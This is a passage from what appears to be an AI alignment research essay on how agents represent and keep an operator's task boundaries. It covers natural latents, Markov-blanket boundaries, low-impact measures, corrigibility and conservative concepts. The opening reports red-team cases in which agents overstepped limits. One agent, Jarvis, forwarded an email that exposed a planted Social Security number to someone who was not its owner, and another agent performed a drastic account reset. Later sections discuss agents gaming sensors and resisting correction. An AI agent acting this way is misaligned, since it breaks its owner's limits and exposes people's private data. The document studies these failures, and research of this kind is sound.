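In a third case, the researchers planted a US Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused when someone who wasn't its owner asked for the Social Security number in an email. When the same person asked it to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number.

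The agents did keep to some limits. For instance, they refused to help forge the sender of an email, and one refused to modify a data file directly when it only had permission to use the official interface. Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses without measuring how common they are, so the cases don't show how often agents overstep. The owners had also set few explicit limits. The agents could run any command and even edit their own instructions, so most of the boundaries they crossed were ones a human assistant would have understood without being told.

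In October 2026, OpenAI also reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than the company intended.

### Representing a limit and acting on it

An agent can overstep a limit in two ways. Its world model may lack the limit, or may include it without this affecting what the agent does. Shared concepts would help in the first case. In the second, the agent would overstep the limit even if it understood the operator's concepts perfectly.

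The comparisons between models and people mostly bear on whether an agent would lack the concept of a limit. They suggest that an agent would probably have the broad concepts in an operator's order but might disagree with people about what falls under them. They can't show whether an agent would act on these concepts, because the models only sorted objects, named examples or scored somebody else's behaviour.

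Ash's case contains signs of both problems. Ash called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests that it represented the step as drastic. But it asked the person who wanted the deletion, not the account's owner, who would lose email. The conversation doesn't show whether Ash had no concept of the owner's authority over the account or had one and didn't apply it. Ash's words are also imperfect evidence of its concepts, since a model can produce the word "nuclear" because people often use it in such conversations.

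The Jarvis case is the clearest example of a limit that an agent could represent. While the researchers were preparing the mailbox, Jarvis declined to send an email containing the Social Security number, so they had to plant the number themselves. It could therefore recognize such a number as sensitive, yet it later forwarded the email with the number in it. Jarvis may have represented the limit but not checked its action against it. Or it may have followed a narrower limit than its owner's, one that covered requests mentioning the number but not every action that reveals it.

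Doug refused some requests on its owner's behalf, which suggests that it distinguished its owner from other people. But it acted on this distinction only when something else about the request seemed wrong.

To separate these explanations, researchers could copy the agent just before it acts and ask the copy whether the email contains a Social Security number and whether this person may have it. Correct answers would show that the agent could work out the limit when asked, but not that it had done so while forwarding the email. Reading the agent's internal representations could help, but a readable signal may have little influence, as Usama and Chang found. Researchers would therefore also have to change the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

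A test of borderline cases could borrow the format of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), in which 64 people sorted 1,008 images, choosing between two categories for each and marking whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The study mainly found that networks can resist deliberately misleading changes to images without sorting images as people do. For a greenhouse agent, the operator could sort a few hundred plans into "allowed" and "not allowed" with the same three levels of confidence. The agent would sort the same plans, then do the job in a simulation where some of the forbidden plans would make the job easier.

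If the agent confidently allowed plans that the operator had confidently forbidden, it would lack the operator's limit. If it sorted the plans correctly but then carried out one it had marked as forbidden, it would have the limit, but too weakly to control its behaviour. Sorting the plans might remind the agent of the limit, so a copy that hasn't seen the list should do the task.

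## Which parts of a task boundary could shared concepts define?

The greenhouse order relies on at least four concepts: the temperature of the air, the inside of the building, the operator's plot, and what the operator meant by the order. The natural latents theorem guarantees agreement only on concepts that meet its conditions, so each of the four must be tested separately. The test is whether, given two things that the operator and the agent can both observe, each alone reveals the concept (redundancy) and the concept accounts for the connection between them (mediation).

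### The air temperature and its limits

The air temperature comes closest to passing, since temperature is approximately a natural latent in a closed container of gas. When the vents are open, though, greenhouse air exchanges heat and molecules with its surroundings. For such a gas near equilibrium, Wentworth and Lorell give the natural latent as temperature, pressure and density together, any two of which determine the third. An agent might therefore track only pressure and density, but it could still work out the temperature the operator means.

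A greenhouse isn't always near equilibrium. On a sunny afternoon the air under the roof can be several degrees warmer than the air at the floor, so "the air temperature" isn't a single number. Under the theory, a concept can be a natural latent given some background information. If the agent knows how strong the sun is and how far the vents are open, it may be able to predict the difference between roof and floor, and could then work out the same average from a thermometer in either place. The operator could also specify the air temperature at plant height.

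The limits of 18 and 24 °C are different, because nothing happens to the air at either temperature. The operator chose them, and no agent would discover them by studying the greenhouse. This does little harm, since an agent that has the concept of temperature needs only the two numbers to apply the rule. Only temperatures close to the limits are doubtful. Suppose the air is equally likely to be at any temperature from 10 to 30 °C, and the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. One reading then leaves an average of about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about whether the air is in range. If the agent keeps the reading between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, the chance that the air is out of range is at most about 0.6%.

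Some limits exist in the world. Wentworth and Lorell describe a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, magnets far apart point in unrelated directions. Above a certain strength, most of them point the same way, and their common direction becomes a natural latent. Freezing is a similar change, so an instruction to keep the pipes from freezing has a limit that any agent with a good model of water would already know.

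### The inside of the building

Wentworth and Lorell use a wooden chair as their example of a solid object. If you know its shape, the position of any one part tells you roughly where all the others are, and the small vibrations of the parts are more or less independent. The shape is also a natural latent over time, because you can see it on either Monday or Friday. The shape of a greenhouse's frame is a natural latent for the same reasons, so an agent that predicts where the walls will be tomorrow has a reason to learn it.

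"Inside" depends on this shape and on how one treats the openings. When the vents are closed, the space within the frame is also the space that shares one body of air. When they are open, the air next to a vent is within the frame but has nearly the temperature of the street. The frame and the body of air are both physical concepts that an agent could learn. The operator still has to choose, but only between two or three candidates, and one question might be enough. The frame seems better for deciding where the agent may move things, and the body of air for deciding what it should heat.

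### Who owns the ground

Now the agent has to decide whether a strip of ground beside the greenhouse belongs to the operator or to the neighbour. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The two observables are soil samples from either end of the strip. They probably contain similar amounts of clay and water, but those amounts don't depend on who owns the ground. After one sample, the uncertainty about the owner is still 1 bit, so the redundancy error is as large as it can be. The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is at least 2 bits. That is more than the initial uncertainty, so the bound guarantees nothing, and better instruments wouldn't improve it. If the operator has manured part of the ground, samples could show where the manure stops, but that line matches the legal boundary only if the operator gardened exactly up to the boundary.

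Suppose the agent can also read two records, such as a land register and the neighbour's deed. Each is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. One record leaves an uncertainty of

H(owner | one record) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The records are independent once you know the true owner, so ownership satisfies mediation exactly. If any other agent makes the same predictions about the records and its model accounts for the connection between them, then by Wentworth and Lorell's bound, that model leaves at most 2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the owner.

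The errors in the two records need to be independent, because records that copy the same survey always agree, even where the survey is wrong. The concept that agents are then sure to share is "the owner according to the survey", which differs from the true owner in 1% of cases. Adding more copies of the survey would not reduce that figure.

An agent can share the concept of the operator's plot if it observes the records, or the practices that go with them, such as who mends the fence and whom people ask for permission. An agent that only measures soil can't share this concept, however capable it is.

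Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same issue for laws, because people often object that social constructs can't be natural abstractions if humans could change them at will. They reply that laws are redundant over all the people, police officers and courts that follow them. An alien who modelled these people with natural latents would have to include their laws. To change the laws, the alien would have to change how people behave, not just how it interprets the same observations. This covers only half of the test, since they leave out mediation, which for something as abstract as a law would probably hold only given many lower-level facts.

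Legal limits therefore move when people change them. If one strip in fifty changed hands each year, a year-old copy of a record would be wrong about 3% of the time, and the uncertainty left after reading it would rise from 0.08 to 0.19 bits. An agent whose boundary follows the operator's plot has to keep checking the records.

### What the operator asked for

The operator's intention is harder to share. Suppose the two observables are the wording of the order and the operator's reactions during the first week. Let the intention be the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the boundary, such as whether the agent may drill into the panes, where the answers are independent and yes and no are equally likely. The wording reveals answers 1 to 7, and the reactions reveal answers 6 to 10. The wording leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the ten answers and the reactions leave 5. Neither observable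 alone determines the intention, so redundancy fails badly.

Only answers 6 and 7 appear in both, and these two form the natural latent between the wording and the reactions. An agent that remembers only these two can predict the reactions from the wording as well as an agent that remembers all seven. The theorem therefore guarantees that agents share two of the ten answers. The operator can increase the overlap by expressing the same limits in several separate ways, for example with a written order, worked examples and a list of forbidden plans.

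Some questions may have no answer for the operator and the agent to share. The operator may never have thought about drilling into the panes, and would have to decide when the agent asked.

### Rules that combine shared concepts

Learners can share each concept in a rule without converging on the rule itself as a concept. Suppose the neighbour keeps some potted plants in the greenhouse, and the agent may move a plant only if the plant is inside the greenhouse and belongs to the operator. The two conditions are independent, and each is true half the time. Either of two cameras shows whether a plant is inside, and either of two reliable records shows who owns it.

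Neither a camera nor a record alone can determine whether the agent may move the plant. If you pair each camera with a record, either pair can determine it, so redundancy holds over the pairs. But mediation fails, because when the answer is no, the plant may be outside, or the neighbour's, or both, and each pair still shows which. The answer accounts for 0.81 of the 2 bits that the pairs share, leaving 1.19 bits unexplained. An agent that wants to predict one pair from the other has a reason to keep both concepts, but not to keep the rule as a separate concept. It can still work out the answer whenever someone states the rule.

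A rule that combines several concepts is harder to teach by example than a single concept. People can learn "dog" from a few examples because the word has few plausible meanings. But five yes-or-no concepts give 32 kinds of case, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to sort those into allowed and forbidden. A handful of examples would leave most of the 32 kinds undecided. The operator could instead go through all 32, or state the rule in terms of the five concepts. With twenty concepts there are about a million kinds of case, so only stating the rule is practical.

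### Boundaries as Markov blankets

An agent might not need such a list if it had a general concept of a limit it should respect. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch looks for such a concept in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. He divides the world into the inside of a living system, its environment and the boundary between them. The environment influences the system through the passive part of the boundary, and the system influences the environment through the active part. If the neighbour's household is the system, the passive part might include the doorbell and the letterbox, and the active part might include the letters the neighbour sends.

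The boundary is approximately a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside independent once you know their values. Critch measures how far it falls short in each direction. One measure is infiltration, which at each time step is

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Here V′ and A′ are the values at the next step, and I is the number of bits that the environment gives about them beyond what V, A and P already give. If the greenhouse agent rings the neighbour's doorbell, its influence passes through P, so there is no infiltration. Suppose instead that it tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to divert the neighbour's hot water, and the neighbour's radiators go cold whenever it diverts the water. The result of each toss can then be read from the radiators, which is an infiltration of 1 bit per hour. The other measure, exfiltration, counts information that leaks out of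 the system without passing through A.

Critch's definition also requires the system to make decisions that preserve it as this kind of system. This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary because each opens according to its own decision rules. Similarly, the agent could enter the neighbour's house if the neighbour let it in.

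Information and causation are general notions, so Critch suspects that respect for boundaries is a "Schelling" concept, meaning one that separate parties would settle on without agreeing on it first. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find.

Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* presents an objection he credits to Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is usually defined by a fixed set of variables in a model of the world. If these variables describe places at particular times, the blanket can surround a greenhouse, which stays where it is. But it can't follow a neighbour who goes to the shop or stays at home depending on the weather, since no fixed set of places and times contains only the neighbour in both cases.

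Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of any variables, including "the temperature of the neighbour's skin", wherever the neighbour is. Demski accepted that the argument had assumed too much, but pointed out that such variables may no longer fit into a causal model, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. Wentworth also agreed that the simplest version of the idea doesn't explain where the agent is. This seems like the main problem for a task boundary, because an agent needs a concept of the neighbour before it can use variables that follow the neighbour around.

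A related dispute concerns the neuroscientist Karl Friston's use of Markov blankets in a theory of living systems. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers in this field confuse blankets as a tool for inference with blankets as physical edges. The difference matters because the mathematics doesn't determine which boundary an operator meant. For a greenhouse, one could draw a blanket at the glass, at the garden fence or around the whole street.

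Even a good definition of a boundary would not define what it means to respect one. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski said he knew of no mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", though he saw no fundamental reason one couldn't exist.

### Is low impact a natural concept?

Low impact would be an even more general limit. Arbital's *Low impact* argues that a list of everything an agent shouldn't disturb depends on human values in complicated ways, and a designer could easily leave something out. But "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training.

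One attempt to state this core measures the distance between a plan's outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. Arbital gives several ways this goes wrong. An agent that cures cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. It might also edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. By the same logic, a greenhouse agent could grow a good crop of tomatoes and then destroy it to leave the local market undisturbed.

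To rule this out, the designer has to exempt the consequences that people want. If an agent paints all cars pink, it is fine for people to notice, but not for the paint to contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Both are consequences of completing the task, and the obvious difference is that people mind only the second. But a measure that relies on what people mind loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive. Arbital discusses a neutral test, which allows the consequences that follow from most ways of doing the task. This works for the cars, but someone who orders an agent to shut down a nuclear plant wants it to release less radioactivity than is typical.

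*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma that its author at first took as strong evidence against a simple core. An agent that is penalized for every effect, including those that other people cause, has a reason to stop people from acting, while an agent that is penalized only for its own effects has a reason to get others to do the damage.

These examples make it unlikely that every capable agent would share a single concept of "affect nothing outside" with its operator. As Arbital suggests, an impact measure could still be useful for the smaller job of sorting a plan's effects by size, so that the agent asks the operator about the largest ones first.

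### Is corrigibility a natural concept?

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that corrigibility could follow from a single concept. They compare two cooks. The first wants only to bake one cake, and doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards. The second bakes the same cake, but works with other chefs in a restaurant and wants the restaurant to succeed. This chef avoids wasting ingredients, leaves the eggs where the others will find them and keeps the counters clear, because nobody knows what the next customer will order.

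Baking is a subgoal for the second cook, and it comes with unstated limits on how much it can interfere with other subgoals. Many different goals require clean plates, counter space and money, so Wentworth and Lorell hope that most subgoals come with roughly the same limits, whatever the final goal is. An agent that kept to these limits would leave other agents' resources alone and make its actions easy to predict, even if it had no final goal.

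A commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. The commenter argued that an agent that pursued only generally useful subgoals might turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and have no reason to respect anyone with different aims. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the agent would do so only where this didn't interfere with other agents' subgoals. That answers the objection if this limit protects the subgoals of outsiders as well as colleagues, but nobody has yet worked out that protection formally.

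Another commenter compared the limits to property rights, with an agent paying an internal price for everything it uses up. This would give the concept of ownership a basis that doesn't depend on any particular land register. Economists can prove that efficient allocations correspond to a set of prices, but only under certain assumptions, such as that one person's demand doesn't depend on what others have. Without that assumption, there can be several solutions. For example, if a social network is worth more the more people use it, everyone could end up on either of two networks, and the networks' own features don't determine which. Two capable agents might then settle on different systems of prices, so an operator couldn't rely on an agent's system matching the local one.

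Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. According to *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, he thinks corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values do. But he also thinks that deferring to others is "anti-natural" for a mind, and that an agent is unlikely to learn it from labelled examples. On this view, a concept can be simple without agents tending to adopt it.

Researchers also disagree about what corrigibility includes. Max Harms compiled a long list of the properties of a corrigible agent and left open whether it was complete. *Simplifying Corrigibility* contrasts his work with a definition that has only one property, not resisting changes to one's goals. On this view, only that property is anti-natural, because a ranking of final outcomes can't easily express it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a way to build this property into an agent. The agent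 predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty, and the method uses these predictions to set its reward when it accepts the changes. This works for nearly any goal without reducing performance.

If designers can add this property to almost any goal, it doesn't have to be a concept that agents arrive at by themselves. The property would let the operator correct a misplaced boundary, but the agent would still need other concepts to know where the boundary is.

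### Narrowing a concept

A designer can also make a learned concept safer by narrowing it, which is the aim of Yudkowsky's conservative concepts. In his example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the concept and three even numbers don't. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives four rules that fit these examples, some of which admit far more numbers than others.

| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 1,000 it admits |
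|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 500 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is simple but not conservative. The last is conservative but only a list, while the two in the middle leave room for new cases that resemble the old ones.

A commenter suggested that this is the same as training a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. But "all odd numbers" classifies all seven examples correctly, so even a heavy penalty for mistakes on them would not count against it. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the agent has to stay close to the cases it knows are good.

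His burrito example shows the benefit. An agent sees five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that fits these examples, nothing stops it from adding poison, because none of them contained any. The designer could include a burrito with botulinum toxin as a bad example, but then the agent might use ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would exclude all three, since the five good burritos were free of poison. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves, not to pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

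The same idea applies to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative agent would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could assemble one with molecular machines. It could also ask the user about any unusual step. For the greenhouse, turning up the heater would be usual and diverting the neighbour's hot water would be unusual.

The conservative concept should be the one that gives permission, because an agent that narrows its concept of what it may affect does less. If it instead narrows its concept of what belongs to the neighbour, it protects less.

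Narrowing works well when the agent already shares the underlying concept. Suppose the agent treats a strip of ground as the operator's only if both records from the ownership example agree that it is. About 1 in 10,000 of the strips it enters would then belong to the neighbour, compared with 1 in 100 if it used a single record, but it would also stay off about 2% of the operator's own strips. Similarly, an agent that shares the concept of the air in the greenhouse could leave out the sealed air between the panes until the operator decides whether to include it.

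Arbital warns that a narrow concept can still admit a few dangerous cases, which a powerful agent may find when it searches for the best plan. Counting the cases that a rule admits also requires dividing the world into cases. This is easy for whole numbers, but for burritos or strips of ground it depends on the agent's ontology.

When an agent lacks the concept that defines its task boundary, narrowing its rule doesn't make its choices more accurate. Suppose an agent must stay off a neighbour's land but can only measure soil, and soil type has nothing to do with ownership. It learns the rule "sandy ground" from a few labelled strips, and half of the new strips it enters belong to the neighbour. If it narrows the rule to "sandy ground with little lime", it enters fewer strips, but half of them are still the neighbour's. Even if its rule admitted only one new flower bed, there would still be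 a 50% chance that the bed was the neighbour's.

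## What would keep the boundary in place when the agent's concepts change?

An anchor is whatever ties the words of a task boundary to a particular thing in the agent's world model. Even if an operator and an agent share a concept today, the agent's next update can change its model so that the operator's rule applies to something else. To keep the boundary in place through such an ontology shift, the anchor has to tie the words to the same thing in a new model that divides the world differently.

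### Pointers, translations and searches

The simplest anchor is a fixed pointer from the rule to one variable in the agent's network, such as the number a monitor reads to determine whether a place is inside the boundary. This pointer needs no maintenance. But further training can move the concept elsewhere in the network, and the pointer then refers to whatever has taken its place. The variable still has a value, so nothing signals the change. The operator could instead freeze a copy of the old model and have the agent consult it about the boundary. The copy's concepts would never change, but it couldn't evaluate plans involving things its concepts don't cover, such as a duct between the greenhouse and the shed.

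A translation, such as de Blanc's map φ, carries the old labels over to the new model. It can at least show when a label no longer fits cleanly, as when the middle cell of the corridor came out half inside the boundary. But several maps can fit equally well, and each new translation builds on the last one, including any errors in it.

A third option is to write a program that looks for the concept and run it again after every update. In the diamond example, the program could search the agent's model for clusters of six things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar clusters. It would find carbon wherever the model stored it. But the programmers would have to know roughly how the model represents things, and with a neural network they don't automatically have that knowledge. A loosely written search also matches things outside the concept. For example, "a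 space with glass walls that my heater warms" fits the greenhouse, but once someone opens the duct it also fits a glazed shed next door.

### Examples and questions

A designer can also tie a word to whatever caused a set of examples. The operator stores some photographs of the greenhouse, and after each update the agent works out again what produced them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer that sees healthy patients through a webcam. Its goal needs to be about the patients themselves rather than the webcam images. Arbital's *Environmental goals* suggests starting with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence each other, because statisticians already have methods for finding hidden causes in them.

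This anchor has the advantage of not depending on the old model at all. But a photograph has many causes, including the greenhouse, the light, the camera and the operator's decision to take the picture, and the agent has to pick the right one each time. If two candidates were present for every photograph, the agent can't tell from the photographs which one is right.

The agent could ask the operator, if it can still find the operator in its new model. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent told that its programmers consist of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields and not know whom to ask. Questions also work only if the two sides already divide things up in similar ways. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer in a foreign country points at a stranger's drink and orders "one of those". The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, and the customer nods. In the same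 example, if the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, a customer who expected something blue could end up with something pink.

### A natural latent over fixed observables

The last candidate ties the boundary to observables the operator chooses, and uses the mathematics of natural latents to check whether the agent's new concepts can still express the old concept. The procedure has five steps.

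1. Before the agent starts, the operator picks two observables, X₁ and X₂, and a rule for reading the concept off X₁. The agent can't change any of these.
2. After each update, the agent compares what its old and new models predict for the two observables.
3. It measures how far the new model's variables fall short of mediation, and how much uncertainty about the concept each observable leaves under the new model (redundancy).
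4. From these errors it calculates a limit on H(old concept | new variables).
5. If the predictions differ too much or the limit is too high, it keeps to places that were clearly inside before, and asks the operator.

Suppose the concept is "inside the greenhouse", X₁ is a camera picture of a place and X₂ is the place's label on the operator's site plan. The operator reads "inside" from a picture that shows glass all round. If the mediation error is 0.02 bits and each observable leaves at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the concept, then by Wentworth and Lorell's bound the agent's new variables leave at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12 bits. For each state of those variables, the agent can then find the label that the picture would most likely show under the new model, and use those labels as its rule.

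The mediation test detects when an agent has merged the air of the greenhouse with that of the shed. Suppose half the places it now calls "the air" are in the shed. If the agent knew only that a place was in "the air", it could still learn the plan's label from the picture, so the variable leaves a full bit of the connection unexplained. The variable fails the test, and this gives the agent a reason to keep the distinction. Efficient prediction alone didn't give it one.

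Redundancy fails when the two observables no longer match. Suppose the operator builds an extension and doesn't redraw the plan, so that 10% of the places marked "outside" now have glass around them. If the plan marks half of all places as outside, the uncertainty about whether the picture shows a place as inside or outside, after reading the plan, is 0.5 × 0.47 ≈ 0.23 bits. The limit rises to about 0.49 bits, and the agent asks whether the extension counts.

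### Why the observables have to stay fixed

It would be natural to let the agent choose better observables as it learns. It might begin with the camera and the plan, then replace the plan with a laser scan, and later replace the camera with a map of air currents. Each new pair could agree closely with the one before it. But the agent would then be comparing each concept only with the previous one, and the errors add up:

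H(C₀|Cₙ) ≤ H(C₀|C₁) + H(C₁|C₂) + … + H(Cₙ₋₁|Cₙ)

C₀ is the operator's original concept and Cₙ is the agent's concept after n updates. Tracing Cₙ back to C₀ requires going through every version in between, and each step can add uncertainty.

If each update allows 0.12 bits of uncertainty, ten updates allow 1.2 bits in the worst case. A yes-or-no question never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so the limit no longer rules anything out. In a milder case, each update flips the label of 1.6% of places at random, which corresponds to about 0.12 bits, and some later flips undo earlier ones.

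| Updates | Limit if the agent compares each concept with the last | Share of wrong labels if each update flips 1.6% at random | Limit if the agent tests against the original observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 bits | 1.6% | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 0.60 bits | 8% | 0.12 bits |
| 10 | 1.2 bits (no limit) | 14% | 0.12 bits |
| 50 | 6 bits (no limit) | 40% | 0.12 bits |

The last column doesn't grow, because every test goes back to the same picture and the same plan. The limit after the fiftieth update depends on the errors in the fiftieth model, not on the other 49 updates. It rises if the new model explains the observables worse. A replacement camera is a new observable, so the operator should run it alongside the old one for a while and count the mismatch between them as one link in a chain.

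### What 0.12 bits allows

If the agent's uncertainty about a yes-or-no label is 0.12 bits, its best guess is wrong in between about 1.6% and 6% of places, or 3 to 12 places out of 200. The error rate is highest when the agent is certain about 88% of places and has no idea about the other 12%. It is lowest when the agent is slightly and equally unsure about every place. If the true uncertainty is below the 0.12-bit limit, there can be fewer mistakes.

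These are averages over the situations the model expects, but an agent's choices affect which situations arise. In the first case, suppose the agent's plans make the 12% of undecided places eight times as common as expected. Those places would then make up 96% of the ones it deals with, and its best guess would be wrong 48% of the time overall. This can happen without the agent intending it. If the cheapest heat is in places whose status is unclear, a search for cheap plans will lead there.

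A partial answer is to repeat the tests for each plan, using the observations the new model predicts the plan would produce. If a plan involved hanging sheets of glass around the neighbour's flower bed, the camera would show "inside" while the site plan still showed "outside", so the redundancy test would fail for that plan even though it passes on average. But a plan that also altered the site plan would pass. Arbital warns that a correlation between a sensor and the thing it measures will break down if an AI optimizes the sensor reading hard enough. So at least one observable has to be out of the agent's reach, and the agent shouldn't be searching for plans that pass the test.

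### How strict can the test be?

An operator might want to demand much less than 0.12 bits, but noise in the observables limits what any concept can achieve. In *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), Alice sees a fair coin flip and Bob sees the same flip, except that 1% of the time a new random flip replaces it. Their observations still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but a constant is now the only thing each can work out with certainty and be sure the other has too.

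*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how small a variable's mediation and redundancy errors can both be when the readings follow a bell curve. Suppose the air temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 °C and two thermometers have independent errors of 1 °C, so that their readings have a correlation of 0.9. No variable can then have both errors below 0.18 bits, even under the looser kind of redundancy that allows noisy variables. Better thermometers don't lower this limit, which is 0.21 bits when their errors are 0.2 °C.

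This happens because more precise readings support a more precise concept, whose last digits always differ between the two observers. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows the same effect with a die of unknown bias that Alice and Bob each roll many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however many rolls she started with.

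The floor applies only when a single variable has to meet both conditions. A boundary can avoid it because the operator's concept only needs redundancy and the agent's variables only need mediation. The yes-or-no question "is the air between 18 and 24 °C?" leaves out the last digits of the temperature, and one reading with an error of 0.2 °C left only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Anchoring coarse labels therefore seems much more promising than anchoring precise quantities.

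### When learning changes the predictions

The second step of the procedure requires the old and new models to make the same predictions about the observables, because the translation theorem assumes that they do. But an agent usually changes its concepts because the new ones predict better.

Suppose the old and new models' forecasts of tomorrow's thermometer reading center on the same value, with standard deviations of 2 °C for the old model and 1 °C for the new one. The forecasts diverge by about 0.46 bits, which a strict test would reject. Yet the agent has only become better at forecasting the weather, and nothing about the greenhouse has changed.

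In a 2025 forum discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader pointed out that if the theorems had a version for approximate agreement, there would have to be a translation between a superintelligence's concepts and people's for any part of the world that it was not much better than people at predicting. Wentworth agreed, but said that the theorems aren't always robust when agreement is only approximate. Another reader noted that agents who agree at the outset can keep learning from new data, because a concept that is an exact function of another remains an exact function of it whatever they observe. Wentworth expected such updates to run into the same robustness problem when the match is only approximate.

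For a boundary, there is a way to relax the requirement (it isn't in the paper, though it uses the same reasoning). The operator's concept is a reading f(X₁), such as "the picture shows glass all round", and the rule for the reading doesn't change. So the agent can do the whole calculation with the new model's probabilities:

H(f(X₁) | new variables) ≤ e_med + H(f(X₁) | X₂)

This follows as the original bound does, with f(X₁) in place of the other agent's variable. The old model's predictions don't appear anywhere, so a better weather forecast does no harm as long as the camera and the site plan still agree with each other. The agent can therefore treat a difference in predictions as a warning rather than a failure.

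Another test also avoids the assumption. According to *A Robust Natural Latent over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a variable that stays approximately natural in a blend of several models, whatever weight each model gets, is approximately natural under every one of them. For example, if a firm averages several models of share prices and one of them outputs random numbers, no concept of "market conditions" will stay approximately natural as that model's weight goes up. An agent could blend its old and new models and check whether "inside" stays approximately natural at every weighting.

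These tests would at least detect a failure like the million-bit mismatch in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. One commenter there thought that a realistic agent would keep two incompatible theories, each with its own concepts, and try to find out which was right, rather than force both into one set of concepts. An agent could do that with a boundary by treating a place as inside only if it is inside under both theories. The agent would do less until it knew which theory to believe, but it wouldn't have to decide on a translation before then.

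### Water before and after chemistry

The relaxed test still assumes that the reading captures what the operator meant. The discovery that water is H₂O shows how that assumption can fail. Until the 1780s, most chemists thought that water was an element. Suppose one of them gave odds of one in a thousand that water would split into two gases. A model that knows chemistry is practically certain that it will under the right conditions, so their predictions differ by about 10 bits for each sample tested. Another forum commenter saw this as an obvious breakdown of predictive agreement, although we want to say that people had the same concept of water before and after the discovery.

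The models still agree about many other things, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils. An operator could use only those as observables, and the theorem would then guarantee that chemistry can express the old concept. But that concept would be "liquid that freezes and boils at these temperatures", which may not be what people meant by "water".

Philosophers have debated what people mean by words like "gold" and "water". In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that a description people use to pick something out doesn't have to define it. They may pick out gold by its yellow colour, but if the colour turned out to be an illusion, it would still be gold. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different composition, which he called XYZ. He held that even in 1750, when nobody could have told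 the two liquids apart, the English word "water" referred to whatever was the same liquid as the samples around its speakers, and so not to XYZ. Chemists later found out what that liquid was.

An anchor made of readings behaves like a description, so XYZ would count as water. An anchor made of samples is closer to Putnam's account. Let X₁ be a batch of rainwater and X₂ a batch from a well, with each variable including everything anyone could ever measure about its batch. An agent that has learned chemistry needs variables that explain why both batches give off hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportion, so the mediation condition requires its concept of water to include the composition. Taking the batches from different sources also keeps incidental properties, such as the temperature of a particular tank, out of the concept.

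I think the tradeoff is that readings provide a guarantee but leave the concept as crude as the readings, while samples let the concept improve without the agreement that the theorem needs.

 The choice may differ from one word to the next. For a cooling tank, any liquid that freezes and boils like water might do.

Samples don't settle everything either. Putnam accepted that what counts as "the same liquid" depends partly on people's interests. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, looks like ordinary water and boils only about a degree higher, but plants stop growing if they get nothing else. An agent with permission to water the tomatoes would have to know whether heavy water counts, and it couldn't tell from a sample bucket of well water. The same bucket is a sample of H₂O, of a liquid and of the operator's property, and philosophers call the question of which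 one is meant the qua problem.

The word "greenhouse" in the operator's order is easier to anchor in one respect, because it refers to one particular building. Kripke held that a name goes on referring to the thing people first gave it to, however much their beliefs about that thing change. An agent can use "greenhouse" the same way if it can track the building from day to day, which it can do by the shape of the frame.

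### Comparing descriptions instead of predictions

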